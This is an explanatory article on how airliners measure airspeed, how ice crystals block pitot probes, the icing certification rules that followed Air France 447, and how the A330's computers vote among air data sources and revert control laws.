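# How airliner flight controls respond when airspeed and other air data become unreliable

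## How an airliner measures its speed through the air

Air data are the quantities that an aircraft derives from the air around it, chiefly airspeed, Mach number, pressure altitude and angle of attack. Pilots rely on air data, and so do the computers of fly-by-wire airliners, which use them to steer the aircraft and keep it within safe limits, a function called envelope protection. Airspeed is unreliable when one or more of the displayed airspeeds are wrong, or when the crew cannot trust them. The cause is often an ordinary blockage in the small tubes from which an aircraft gets its speed, and Airbus' *Airspeed information whatever the conditions* (2025) lists ice, dust, sand, plants and insects among the things that block them.

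The best-known case is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French safety investigation authority, BEA, traces the accident to a temporary disagreement between the measured airspeeds, followed by a stall that the crew never diagnosed. Ice crystals had probably obstructed the probes, causing the disagreement. When airspeeds disagree, designers can have the computers drop protections, keep using data that may be false, or take speed from another source. Which of these is safest depends on what the probes measure and how much of the aircraft's behaviour relies on that measurement.

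### From two pressures to a speed

An airliner usually calculates its airspeed from two measured pressures. Static pressure is the pressure of the atmosphere at the aircraft's height. Total pressure is the pressure in a tube that brings the oncoming air to a stop. Gracey (1980), in *Measurement of Aircraft Speed and Altitude*, calls the difference between them impact pressure. This difference exists only because the aircraft is moving through the air.

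A pitot probe, a heated tube that faces forward, senses total pressure through an opening at the front. A small hole further back lets moisture drain away, according to *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the handbook for pilots from the US regulator, the FAA. Static ports, which are holes in the side of the fuselage, sense static pressure. A well-placed pitot probe has almost no error, according to Haering (1995) in *Airdata Measurement and Calibration*. Static pressure is harder to measure because the aircraft disturbs the air around it, making the pressure along the fuselage higher than the true value in some places and lower in others. Engineers look for a spot where the error is small, then correct for what remains. This remaining "position error" changes with speed, angle of attack and flap setting.

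The ratio of the two pressures gives the Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. For air below the speed of sound, Gracey's equation reduces to

pt/ps = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

where pt is total pressure and ps static pressure. Turned round, it becomes

M = √(5 [(pt/ps)^(2/7) − 1])

Total pressure is 1.52 times static pressure at Mach 0.8, but only 1.06 times at Mach 0.3. An aircraft can calculate its Mach number accurately from accurate measurements of these two pressures alone, because the formula doesn't use temperature or air density.

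Several kinds of airspeed are given in knots. True airspeed is the aircraft's speed relative to undisturbed air. A computer calculates it by multiplying the Mach number by the speed of sound, which depends only on temperature (in knots, it is about 38.97 times the square root of the temperature in kelvin).

Calibrated airspeed answers a different question: how fast would the aircraft have to fly at sea level, in a standard atmosphere, to produce the impact pressure it has now? With impact pressure qc and standard sea-level pressure p0 the answer in knots is

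Vc = 661.5 √(5 [(qc/p0 + 1)^(2/7) − 1])

Calibrated airspeed is approximately the speed shown on the pilot's speed scale. *General definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines it as indicated airspeed corrected for position and instrument error.

Equivalent airspeed is calibrated airspeed corrected for the compressibility of air. It is a direct measure of dynamic pressure, ½ρV² (ρ is air density and V is true airspeed), which governs the forces on the wing and the structure. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) gives true airspeed as equivalent airspeed times the square root of the ratio of sea-level to local air density. An A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 has a true airspeed of 461 knots, a calibrated airspeed of 272 knots and an equivalent airspeed of about 257 knots. *Determination of airspeed*, from an Embry-Riddle aeronautical university textbook,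 explains that an airspeed indicator is a pressure gauge with a scale in knots.

### How one wrong pressure spreads

The A330 has three computers that calculate airspeed, each with two parts. The air data reference (ADR) turns probe measurements into airspeed, Mach number and altitude. The inertial reference (IR) uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate attitude and ground speed without measuring the outside air.

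A single blocked tube can upset many readings because, as BEA sets out, the aircraft calculates them in sequence, using earlier results to produce later ones. The ADR first computes Mach from the two raw pressures. It uses Mach to determine the position-error correction, then uses the corrected static pressure to calculate calibrated airspeed and pressure altitude (the height at which a standard atmosphere would have that pressure). The ADR also uses Mach to correct the temperature reading, because air warms up as the temperature probe brings it almost to rest. It uses the corrected temperature to calculate true airspeed. The IR then calculates the wind from the difference between true airspeed and ground speed.

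So an error in total pressure gets into everything downstream. BEA works through the case of an A330-200 flying at Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind, with a pitot probe so obstructed that the computed Mach number falls to 0.3:

| Quantity | Real value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pressure altitude | 35,000 ft | about 34,700 ft |
| Calibrated airspeed | 272 kt | 97 kt |
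| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 kt | 182 kt |
| Wind | 30 kt headwind | 249 kt tailwind |

The last row looks absurd, but it is just subtraction. Ground speed is still 431 knots, since the inertial half of the computer has no fault, and 431 minus 182 is 249. (A hurricane-force tailwind that springs up in seconds is also a decent hint that something is wrong with a pressure.)

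According to Barthe (2007), in Airbus's safety magazine, an obstructed pitot probe makes speed and Mach readings wrong but leaves altitude and vertical speed correct, whereas an obstructed static port makes all of them wrong. This holds for most aircraft, but on the A330-200 the static ports need a sizeable correction that depends on Mach, so a false Mach number produces a false altitude. In the conditions of flight 447, the indicated altitude dropped by 300 to 350 feet on two of the ADRs and by about 80 feet on the third, whose static ports are elsewhere on the fuselage. On the longer A330-300, the correction is negligible in cruise.

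A blocked probe can make indicated speed read too low or too high. If the blockage lets the pressure in the tube fall towards static pressure, indicated speed drops sharply, as in the table. If the blockage traps the pressure in the tube, indicated speed rises as the aircraft climbs, because static pressure falls while the trapped pressure stays the same. By the formula for calibrated airspeed, a tube sealed at standard sea-level pressure would show roughly 300 knots at 4,700 feet, whatever the aircraft's actual speed. Something like this happened to a Birgenair Boeing 757 in February 1996, after insects had probably blocked one probe. According to BEA's summary of the accident, the captain's display showed 350 knots in the climb towards 4,700 feet. In response to the false reading, the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle reduced thrust, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled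 and hit the sea.

### Angle of attack, lift and the two limits

Gracey writes that a pilot needs to know the airspeed to avoid losing control at low speed and to avoid exceeding the aircraft's aerodynamic and structural limits at high speed.

The low-speed limit comes from how a wing makes lift. Lift equals dynamic pressure times wing area times a lift coefficient, which depends mainly on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The coefficient rises with this angle until it peaks at the critical angle. Beyond that, the coefficient falls and the wing is stalled. Lift must equal weight in level flight, so as an aircraft slows and dynamic pressure drops, it needs a higher angle of attack to stay level. The low-speed limit is the speed at which it reaches the critical angle.

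An aircraft needs more lift to turn or pull up. The load factor, which is the ratio of lift to weight, is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a level turn with 60 degrees of bank. Because lift is proportional to the square of speed, the stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so it is 41% higher in that turn than in steady level flight.

In steady flight, angle of attack is the pitch attitude (the angle of the nose above the horizon) minus the angle of climb. An aircraft can therefore be deeply stalled and falling fast with its nose slightly up. Airliners measure angle of attack with sensors on the side of the forward fuselage. Haering compares the common type, the flow vane, to a small weather vane connected to an angle transducer. The wing bends the air upwards ahead of it, so the raw reading needs calibration too.

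Interpreting the angle of attack also requires a Mach number, because at high Mach the compressibility of the air causes buffet (heavy shaking) at smaller angles. On the A330, the angle that triggers the stall warning is roughly constant below Mach 0.3, declines steadily to about Mach 0.75 and then drops more steeply. A false Mach number can therefore set the warning threshold at the wrong angle even when the angle-of-attack vane is working correctly.

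Overspeed is the danger at the other end of the speed range. Airliners have a maximum operating speed (VMO) and a maximum operating Mach number (MMO), which protect against structural overload and flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration of the airframe. Overspeed is less dangerous than flying too slowly. BEA notes that the drag of a modern airliner wing rises so sharply at high speed that exceeding the speeds shown to be free of flutter in test flights is extremely unlikely, perhaps impossible. Pilots still regard overspeed as a serious risk, in part because their training emphasizes it and the warning is insistent.

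Airspeed is useful because it puts the stall and the maximum operating speed, VMO, on one scale. For a given weight, load factor and flap setting, each speed corresponds to one angle of attack (with some adjustment for Mach), so the speed tape can show the margins to both the stall and VMO in knots. The A330 does not show its pilots the angle of attack directly. One degree of angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise, compared with 5 knots at take-off or on approach. At Mach 0.8, an A330 flies about 1.5 degrees, or around 40 knots, from its stall warning. The range of usable speeds narrows with altitude because the minimum Mach number rises in thinner air while MMO stays the same.

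Airspeed is an indirect measure of how close the wing is to stalling. The wing stalls at a particular angle of attack, and the speed at which it reaches that angle depends on weight and manoeuvre. Using the same relation, one can also estimate airspeed from weight, load factor and angle of attack, without a pitot probe.

Satellite navigation is not an easy substitute for airspeed measurement, because it measures speed over the ground, while a wing's lift depends on speed through the air. The forecast chart for flight 447's route included a jet stream of 85 knots, twice the margin between cruise speed and the stall warning. A pilot who treated ground speed as airspeed in such a wind could be past that limit even though the displayed speed looked normal.

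### Why fly-by-wire computers need air data

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which position the control surfaces. The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. In normal operation, pushing or pulling the sidestick commands a load factor and moving it sideways commands a roll rate, and the computers calculate the deflections needed to produce them. Because every command passes through software, the software can also limit what the pilot commands. With the A330's high-angle-of-attack protection working, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft.

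The computers need air data for the first job because the force from a control surface grows with dynamic pressure. At twice the equivalent airspeed, the same deflection produces four times the force. The computers therefore have to scale the deflection, or an aircraft that handled well on approach would be far too sensitive in cruise. In BEA's example of Mach 0.8 read as 0.3, the computed dynamic pressure would be about a seventh of the real one, and a computer that relied on it would command far too much deflection.

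The flight controls also need air data to enforce some limits. The A330's full set of protections covers pitch, bank, load factor, high speed and high angle of attack. Inertial sensors can supply the measurements for the first three. Only the last two, which guard against overspeed and stall, need air data. Airbus calls the mode with all five protections normal law. The modes below it are alternate law, which has reduced protections, and direct law, which has none.

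### Three channels and what they have in common

Airliners usually guard against a faulty sensor by carrying several. The A330 has three pitot probes and six static pressure sensors, and small units called air data modules convert their pressures into electrical signals. These signals go to three air data references (ADRs), which each calculate speed independently. The captain's probes feed ADR 1, the first officer's feed ADR 2 and the standby probes feed ADR 3. Each set of probes has its own computer to control heating. The cockpit also has a standby instrument that takes pressure directly from the tubing, bypassing the ADRs. It uses the same probes as ADR 3, so a fault in those probes can affect both.

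When one of the three channels is wrong, its reading can be rejected because it disagrees with the other two. Airbus now offers a function that identifies the faulty source and automatically switches the display away from it, a job pilots otherwise do by hand. All of this depends on the channels failing separately.

An airliner's air data references (ADRs) have separate wiring and do their own calculations, but the same outside conditions can affect them all. Their probes sit close together near the nose, work on the same principle and fly through the same weather, so ice that disrupts one may well disrupt the others. They also all depend on the shape of the nose. Safety First's *Look out for Ice Ridges on the Lower Nose Fuselage* (2018) describes how ridges of ice there can make the ADRs give airspeeds below the real one, even when nothing is inside the probes. A ground crew's mistake can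 affect every probe too. On 18 July 2018, an A330 took off from Brisbane with covers still on all three pitot probes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off* reports that the main displays showed either warning flags or unrealistically low speeds for the rest of the flight, and that the standby display was no help either.

A reading that seems to come from an independent source can also depend on the same faulty sensors as the cockpit instruments. In October 1996, maintenance staff left adhesive tape over the static ports of an Aeroperu Boeing 757. The crew, flying at night with instruments that gave nonsensical readings, relied on the altitude that the air traffic controller read out to them. But the controller's figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, which got it from the same taped-over ports.

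## How ice crystals block pitot probes, and the certification rules

A single storm cloud can put ice into every pitot probe on an aircraft at once. For decades, regulators tested ice protection mainly against supercooled droplets, which stay liquid well below 0 °C and freeze when they strike a wing or a probe. But near the tops of large thunderstorms, most of the water has already frozen into small crystals. Pilots can fly through these without seeing any ice on the aircraft, and the probe heaters may be too weak to melt the crystals.

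### How crystals fill a heated tube

Ice crystals are dry and hard. BEA explains that they bounce off the outside of the aircraft and the nose of the probe without building up there, but some fly straight into the probe's opening. The air in the tube has come to a stop, but the crystals are far denser than air, so their momentum carries them in. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, describes pitot tubes as typically very efficient collectors of crystals in its *Proposed Special Condition SC-F-62 Flight Instrument External Probes*.

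Inside the tube, the heater has to melt the crystals and the drain holes have to let the water out. If crystals arrive faster than the heater and drain holes can clear them, they pile up and block the oncoming air. The measured pressure then drops towards static pressure. Once the aircraft reaches thinner cloud, the heater melts the blockage and the reading recovers. According to BEA, such blockages occur above 30,000 feet and generally last a minute or two.

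A supercooled droplet is already liquid and only has to warm up, whereas a gram of ice absorbs 334 joules just to melt. If a probe with an opening of half a square centimetre flew at 461 knots through cloud holding 5 grams of ice per cubic metre, about 0.06 grams of ice would enter it every second. Warming that ice from −54 °C and melting it would take about 26 watts, on top of the heat the airstream carries away from the probe. EASA warns that the energy needed can exceed what the older droplet standard required designers to provide.

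Crews get little warning of ice crystals. *Comparisons of Cloud In-Situ Microphysical Properties of Deep Convective Clouds* (Strapp, Schwarzenboeck and colleagues) describes engine failures in this kind of cloud when the pilots' radar showed nothing, or at most the green of light rain. Some pilots reported rain on the windscreen at temperatures far too low for rain, but it was ice melting on the heated glass.

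### The pressures behind the A330 example

In BEA's example of a blocked probe at 35,000 feet, indicated Mach falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which by the pressure formula means that pt/ps falls from 1.52 to 1.06. Static pressure at that height in the standard atmosphere is 238 hectopascals (hPa), so total pressure has fallen from 363 to 254 hPa, and impact pressure (total minus static) from 125 to 15 hPa. The formulas for Mach number and calibrated airspeed also give the readings for milder blockages:

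| Impact pressure left | Total pressure | pt/ps | Indicated Mach | Calibrated airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 363 hPa | 1.52 | 0.80 | 272 kt |
| 90% | 351 hPa | 1.47 | 0.76 | 258 kt |
| 50% | 301 hPa | 1.26 | 0.59 | 194 kt |
| 12% | 254 hPa | 1.06 | 0.30 | 97 kt |

Indicated airspeed varies roughly with the square root of impact pressure, so it falls less steeply than the pressure does. It is still 194 knots when a probe has lost half its impact pressure, and by the time it falls to 97 knots, almost nine-tenths of the pressure is gone.

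The indicated altitude drops because the A330-200 corrects static pressure according to Mach number. The static ports read slightly high in cruise, so the computer subtracts a correction. With a false Mach number of 0.3, it subtracts about 3.4 hPa too little, which makes the altitude read about 300 feet too low at that height.

### What the older tests left out

Appendix C, the older icing standard for large aircraft, has been in use since 1964 and has nearly identical American and European versions. EASA's *Atmospheric Icing Conditions*, the European text, defines the conditions by droplet diameter, liquid water content and temperature. Appendix C does not cover ice crystals, although the operating rules did not prohibit aircraft from flying into them.

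The equipment standard for heated pitot tubes, ETSO-C16a, also did not cover ice crystals. According to EASA, it had a second gap because it specified the water content of undisturbed air. Air bends around the fuselage, and a probe there can be exposed to several times as much water.

Airbus tested its probes more severely than the regulations required. BEA describes ten tests for the Appendix C droplets, in which the probe ran on 106 volts instead of 115, which cut its heating power by about 15%. Airbus multiplied the water content by 1.5 to 2 to allow for the effect of the fuselage, then doubled the result as a margin. Another 16 tests drew on a French military specification and one that Airbus had developed from 1995 onwards, which included rain, ice crystals and mixtures of crystals and droplets. Airbus assumed a crystal diameter of 1 mm.

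Wind tunnels limit what such tests can prove. If a test requires 190 metres per second and 6.3 grams of water per cubic metre, but the tunnel only reaches 161 metres per second, engineers raise the concentration to about 7.4 grams (BEA prints 7.55) so that the same mass reaches the probe each second. They also raise the air temperature to keep the total temperature at the probe the same. Certification authorities accept this method, but the crystals still hit the probe more slowly than they would in flight. According to BEA, no tunnel could reproduce all the conditions a crew might meet, and scientists did not know precisely the size and density of crystals above 30,000 feet.

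In August 2001 the French authority ordered airlines to replace the A330's original Goodrich probes after reports of fluctuating or lost airspeed, most likely caused by ice crystals or water. Both permitted replacements met Airbus's stricter specification, but between February 2005 and March 2009 ten airlines reported 16 incidents in cruise, on A330s and the related A340, in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes. Nine of these incidents occurred in 2008, an increase Airbus could not explain. On 30 March 2009, two months before the loss of Air France flight 447, EASA concluded that the incidents did not justify ordering another change of probes.

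### What engine failures added

British researchers had found this kind of icing half a century earlier. According to Strapp and colleagues, the Royal Aircraft Establishment flew through storms near the equator between 1956 and 1958 and measured up to 6.9 grams of water per cubic metre, mostly ice, over 1.8 nautical miles. A British committee then recommended standards for testing engines and pitot probes in ice crystals. But the industry largely forgot the problem until the late 1990s, when the engines of a commuter aircraft repeatedly lost power near storms.

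Ice crystals can stick inside an engine because they melt on its warm surfaces. The film of water catches more crystals, and the surface cools until ice starts to build. The ice can choke the airflow, or break off and damage the blades or put out the flame. By 2004 an industry working group had collected about 100 engine events from 1990 to 2003 that seemed to be related to weather, mainly ice crystals. Four of the events happened in air colder than −40 °C, where cloud droplets can't stay liquid.

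The working group turned this evidence into a new set of test conditions. The FAA's *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014) adopted them as Appendix D to Part 33, the US regulations for engines. Appendix D's altitude and temperature range extends beyond the old Appendix C limits to cover the known engine events, and goes down to −60 °C.

To set the water content, the group calculated how much water would condense as sea-level air with 90% relative humidity rose into a storm, then multiplied the result by 0.65. For air that starts at 27 °C, a rough calculation gives 7 grams of condensed water per cubic metre at 35,000 feet, or about 4.5 grams after the multiplication. The reduced figure applies to a cloud 17.4 nautical miles across, which an A330 at 461 knots would cross in about two and a quarter minutes. Engineers have to adjust it for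 longer or shorter clouds.

Appendix D treats all the water as ice below −20 °C. In warmer air, it allows for up to 1 gram per cubic metre of supercooled liquid in clouds up to 50 nautical miles long, and half a gram in longer ones. The median crystal size, by mass, is between 50 and 200 microns, far smaller than the 1 mm crystals in Airbus's earlier tests.

The factor of 0.65 is based on limited data. The working group chose it to match the 99th percentile of the British measurements from the 1950s, the only large set available. The accuracy of the instruments used is now in doubt. The flights also sampled no air colder than about −26 °C, so the water content in Appendix D for an airliner cruising at −54 °C rested on theory.

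US rules now require turbojet, turbofan and turboprop engines to run across their flight power range in these icing conditions without unacceptable power loss or damage. For droplets, the rules set specific tests, such as ten minutes at descent power in air containing 2 grams of supercooled water per cubic metre. For crystals, manufacturers can use testing, analysis or both. Honeywell wanted the FAA to drop the ice-crystal conditions in Appendix D until test facilities could reproduce them. The FAA kept them but, until better methods exist, allowed manufacturers to compare a new engine with older ones that had failures in service.

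This leaves much to engineering judgement. The *Engine Icing Working Group Deliverable Document* (2019), from AIA, the main US aerospace trade association, has a chapter on uncertainty in showing compliance, including about where in the engine ice will form.

Goodrich, a supplier, suggested letting aircraft detect ice crystals and leave the cloud, as the FAA allows for some other icing conditions. The FAA refused because it did not think aircraft would detect the crystals early enough to prevent damage. Temperature probes sometimes give false readings in ice crystals, but by then icing inside the engine is often well advanced.

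### The rules for probes since 2014

The FAA first proposed a separate, narrower table of ice crystal conditions for airspeed probes. EASA objected that the table would not cover known failures, and Airbus and Boeing pointed to pitot icing events that the BEA had reported while investigating flight 447. The FAA then dropped the table and applied all of Appendix D to pitot probes.

The resulting text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airspeed indicating system*, requires each airspeed system to have a heated pitot tube or an equivalent means of preventing malfunction in Appendix D conditions. The same requirement applies to the old Appendix C droplets, heavy rain and, depending on the aircraft's approval, freezing drizzle and freezing rain.

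The rain requirement guards against water that stays in the tube after take-off and freezes as the aircraft climbs. The table in the Code of Federal Regulations includes 6 grams of water per cubic metre over 3 nautical miles and 15 grams over half a mile.

A new section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Angle of attack system*, sets the same conditions for angle-of-attack sensors. These sensors previously had no icing rule of their own, although EASA knew of cases in which ice crystals had built up on them.

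Europe followed in March 2015, when EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2015/008/R* (2015) introduced Appendix P to CS-25, the European design code for large aeroplanes. The appendix has the same ice crystal conditions as Appendix D.

The rules apply to new designs. The FAA declined to extend them to existing aircraft because it normally addresses dangers in those aircraft through airworthiness directives, which are binding orders for particular types. An airliner built today to an older approved design may therefore never have had to meet the ice-crystal standard.

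The US text has hardly changed since. In January 2026, *Appendix D to Part 33* of the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the factor of 0.65, and in February 2026 the angle-of-attack rule still referred to Appendix D. As of mid-2025, the latest listed amendment to the airspeed rule was from November 2014.

The FAA left out temperature probes, even though a computer needs air temperature to calculate true airspeed. EASA had wanted one rule for all external probes. EASA's *Icing CWI-4* (2023) records that Europe had guidance on crystal icing for the engine's own air data probes, but the FAA had no equivalent. The regulators had closed that item by June 2024.

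In 2016 EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, published *Ice and Rain Minimum Qualification Standards for Pitot and Pitot-Static Probes*, which sets out a consistent way to test heated probes for the ice and rain they may meet in service. The standard sorts probes by cruising altitude, dividing them at 23,000, 31,000 and 42,000 feet. According to an extract published by GlobalSpec, it relaxes the ice crystal test for some probes in the class up to 31,000 feet if they supply only basic speed or altitude displays. It also instructs users to check whether the installation on a particular aircraft needs a higher class or harsher tests.

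### Flying into the storms to measure them

Airbus obtained better measurements of real clouds between 2010 and 2012 by flying an A340 test aircraft from Darwin in Australia, Cayenne in French Guiana, and Chile. Strapp and colleagues report that the aircraft met an estimated 5.5 grams of ice per cubic metre over short distances, in parts of clouds that airline pilots would routinely cross.

Data from three later research campaigns let researchers compare real clouds with Appendices D and P. A French Falcon 20 flew from Darwin in early 2014 and from Cayenne in May 2015, when a Canadian Convair 580 joined it. NASA's DC-8 flew from Florida that August, mainly to test ways of detecting high concentrations of ice with pilots' radar, but also to collect data the comparison still lacked. The three campaigns made 54 flights through about 115 clouds, between roughly 17,000 and 39,000 feet, and gathered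 data over 29,600 nautical miles. The teams aimed for air near −10, −30, −40 and −50 °C, so the new data come much closer to cruise temperatures than the data from the 1950s.

Measuring so much ice required a new instrument. The researchers' main probe draws in air and crystals, evaporates the ice and measures the humidity. Subtracting the water vapour already in the air gives the amount of ice. They designed the probe to measure up to 10 grams per cubic metre at 200 metres per second, with an accuracy of 20%, and believe it did at least that well. The European half of the project had aimed for better than 10% when measuring crystals and mixed cloud, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database.

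The 50 to 200 micron range of crystal sizes in Appendix D also came from flawed measurements. Crystals shatter when they hit an instrument, and the older devices used on those flights counted the fragments as small crystals, which biased the sizes low. For the new campaigns, the researchers reshaped the probe tips to deflect fragments away and improved the software that filters them out.

These flights give regulators far better data than they had in 2014, but all three campaigns took place in warm, tropical or subtropical air over the ocean. Most known engine failures happened in similar air. Storms over land may differ, and Strapp and colleagues caution that their data may not fully represent the clouds airliners meet worldwide. An advisory committee began using the results to review the two appendices in 2019.

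### What a compliant probe does not guarantee

A probe that meets the rule can still encounter conditions more severe than the rule covers. The water content in Appendix D is a 99th percentile, so about one stretch of storm cloud in a hundred can be expected to hold more, and short bursts can be much denser than the average over 17.4 nautical miles. EASA also reports probe icing events at altitudes up to 45,000 feet and temperatures down to −70 °C, which is colder than Appendix D covers. The FAA knew of only one loss of airspeed data at or just beyond the edge of the Appendix D envelope, and in 2014 it thought it was too early to widen the limits.

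The numbers also describe the open air, but the FAA accepts that the fuselage can concentrate crystals where the probe sits, and requires manufacturers to allow for this. Manufacturers may have to calculate the effect, because a wind tunnel may be too small to hold enough of the fuselage to show it. A test at sea-level pressure may also be easier on the probe than the same ice at 35,000 feet. When the FAA wrote the rule, Airbus said no facility could reproduce the full range of conditions in Appendix D.

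A probe's heater can also weaken years after the probe passed its tests. EASA found that aircraft monitoring, which checks for low current, missed some failures of the heating element. It asked the FAA to add a rule on abnormal heating, but the FAA said this was outside the scope of its rulemaking and that a general rule on warnings already covered unsafe conditions. EASA's own proposal, for smaller aeroplanes, would require an alert whenever any probe heating element is not working normally.

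Ice crystals can block several compliant probes at once because the probes all fly through the same weather. US rules require duplicate pitot tubes to be far enough apart that one bird cannot damage both, but this spacing does not protect them from a storm cloud many miles wide. On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar Boeing 787, a type approved before the crystal rules, was cruising at 40,000 feet north of Darwin. Its crew had been steering around weather that might ice up the engines, as a directive required, when the radar showed a green area with patches of magenta, the colour for turbulence, too close to avoid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that ice affected all three independent pitot systems and that the airspeed readings were erratic for about 17 seconds. Its database held 11 other cases of pitot-static icing on large airliners between 2006 and 2016.

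## How the computers reject air data and change the control law

The flight control computers on an A330 compare three airspeed readings, discard any that differs too much from the others, and combine the rest into one voted value. When the readings fail these checks, the computers stop relying on airspeed and change to a control law with fewer protections. Engineers call this change reversion.

Comparison works very well against one faulty probe, but much less well when ice crystals block several at once.

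### Choosing one speed out of three

BEA describes the logic in the A330's primary flight control computers:

1. In normal operation, the voted speed is the median, which is the middle one of the three readings.
2. If one reading deviates too much from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the two that remain.
3. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2 law.
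4. The computers also change to alternate 2 law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

Suppose BEA's A330 is again cruising at 35,000 feet with a real calibrated airspeed of 272 knots, and its three air data references (ADRs) read 272, 270 and 274 knots. The median, which is the voted speed, is 272. If ice then halves the impact pressure in the third probe, ADR 3 drops to 194 knots and the median becomes 270. The voted speed has changed by only 2 knots, whereas an average of the three readings would be 245 knots, 27 knots below the real airspeed. The median would still be 270 if ADR 3 read zero.

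The BEA doesn't specify how far a reading may deviate before the computers reject it. If the limit were 20 knots, the computers would reject ADR 3 and use the average of the other two, 271 knots. The aircraft would stay in normal law with all its protections, which is appropriate because that average is very close to the true speed.

Suppose ice blocks two probes to about the same degree. ADR 1 still reads the correct 272 knots, but ADR 2 reads 194 and ADR 3 reads 190. The median is 194, so the computers reject ADR 1 as the outlier and average the two wrong readings, which gives 192 knots. They stay in normal law with a speed that is 80 knots too low. The dynamic pressure they calculate from it is about half the real value, so if they scale the controls by that figure, they will move the surfaces about twice as far as they should.

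Only the 30-knot rule could catch this. It in effect tests whether a change in speed is physically plausible. At 35,000 feet, losing 30 knots of calibrated airspeed means losing about 46 knots of true airspeed, which would take a deceleration of about 2.4 g if it happened in one second. Airliners don't slow down that fast, so such a drop almost certainly comes from the probes or, just possibly, from a violent change of wind. But the rule doesn't catch slower drops. If the two bad readings took more than about 2.7 seconds to fall steadily from 272 knots to 192, the voted speed would never fall fast enough to trigger it.

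The order in which the probes fail also matters. If the probe for ADR 3 ices up first, the computers reject ADR 3. If ADR 2 then drops to 194 knots a few seconds later, the computers have one reading of 272 knots and one of 194, with no third reading to show which is right, so they reject both and change the control law. This is much safer than the case with two matching errors, although the same number of probes have failed.

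The table compares these cases. In each, the real speed is 272 knots, the rejection limit is the assumed 20 knots, and the readings fall too slowly to trigger the 30-knot rule.

| Probes | ADR 1 | ADR 2 | ADR 3 | Voted speed | Control law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 272 | 270 | 274 | 272 | normal |
| One blocked | 272 | 270 | 194, rejected | 271 | normal |
| Two blocked, one after the other | 272, rejected | 194, rejected | 97, rejected | none | alternate 2 |
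| Two blocked alike | 272, rejected | 194 | 190 | 192 | normal |
| All three blocked alike | 196 | 194 | 190 | 194 | normal |

### How often the wrong readings win

Two of an airliner's three pitot probes can be blocked at once. BEA's *Serious incident to a Boeing 777 operated by British airways* concerns a crew at Heathrow who abandoned a take-off in June 2021 because all three of their airspeed systems were unreliable. It also mentions two Airbuses at the same airport at around the same time. One was an A320 that had two of its three pitot tubes blocked and also abandoned its take-off. The other had one tube blocked and returned to its stand.

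In flight, the crew may have to overrule the majority themselves. The crew of an A319 did this on a flight to Heathrow through heavy cloud below freezing, according to the UK's air accident investigators (AAIB, 2012). The pilots compared the speeds and altitudes on their displays with GPS data, which didn't depend on the probes, and concluded that only ADR 2 was reliable. Following their checklist, they switched off the other two, which put the aircraft in alternate law. In *Unreliable Speed*, Barthe warns Airbus pilots that two or even all three ADRs can give identical but false data, and tells them not to reject a suspect ADR on instinct.

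BEA's study of 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s in cruise found that the flight controls changed to alternate law in all 13 and stayed there until the end of the flight in 12. This is somewhat reassuring, because matching errors did not keep the computers in normal law throughout any of these cases. But the sample leans towards events that crews noticed. If the readings from two probes had drifted down together and nothing had disconnected, the crew might have had little to report.

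The false speeds in the study were either brief, sharp drops, which are easiest to detect with the 30-knot rule, or drops that then levelled off. The longest continuous period of invalid speed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A level reading is more dangerous for a voting system because, if a second probe settles at about the same value, the error looks like a genuine speed. Some newer monitors address this by comparing the ADRs with a speed that doesn't come from pitot probes.

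### Why the autopilot has its own checks

The A330 has another pair of computers for guidance. They run the autopilot, the autothrust (which adjusts engine power), and the flight director (a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that show how to steer). These computers independently compare the ADRs and stop using any reading that deviates too far from the other two. They need valid data from at least two ADRs and two inertial references to work.

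If one guidance computer loses its valid data, the other can take over the crossbars and the autothrust. If both lose it, the crossbars disappear, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnect. The engines then stay at their current thrust, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot takes over the thrust.

BEA does not give Airbus's reasons for checking the same data twice, but the two sets of computers serve different purposes. The pilots steer through the flight control computers, so these have to keep working in some form. When they lose airspeed data, they need a simpler control law to fall back on. An autopilot can disconnect and leave the flying to the pilots. Separate checks also mean that a fault in one guidance computer can disconnect the autopilot without degrading the flight controls.

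The drawback is that the two sets of computers can assess the same probes differently. After a reversion, the flight control computers usually stay in alternate law, but the guidance computers reset their monitoring when the autopilot disconnects. Once two speeds have agreed for about one second, the crossbars reappear, set to hold a heading and a vertical speed, and the pilots can switch the autopilot and autothrust back on.

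Two airspeed readings can agree even when both are wrong. In seven of BEA's 13 cases, the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event, and in two of those seven the matching speeds were false. In two cases the autothrust never disconnected, and the engines' fan speed ranged between 48% and 100%, presumably because the autothrust was following false readings.

EASA treated this as an unsafe condition in December 2010, and the FAA followed in January 2011 with a directive in the Federal Register (2011). An autopilot using two matching but false speeds could pitch the aircraft up or down abruptly. The FAA considered this urgent enough to skip the usual public comment, and gave airlines 15 days to add a procedure to their flight manuals. After an automatic disconnection and a change to alternate law, pilots were not to re-engage the autopilot or autothrust, or follow the crossbars, even if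 the crossbars had reappeared. They first had to cross-check every speed indication. They could use the automation again only when at least two ADRs had given a reliable speed for at least 30 seconds and the aircraft was stable on its intended path.

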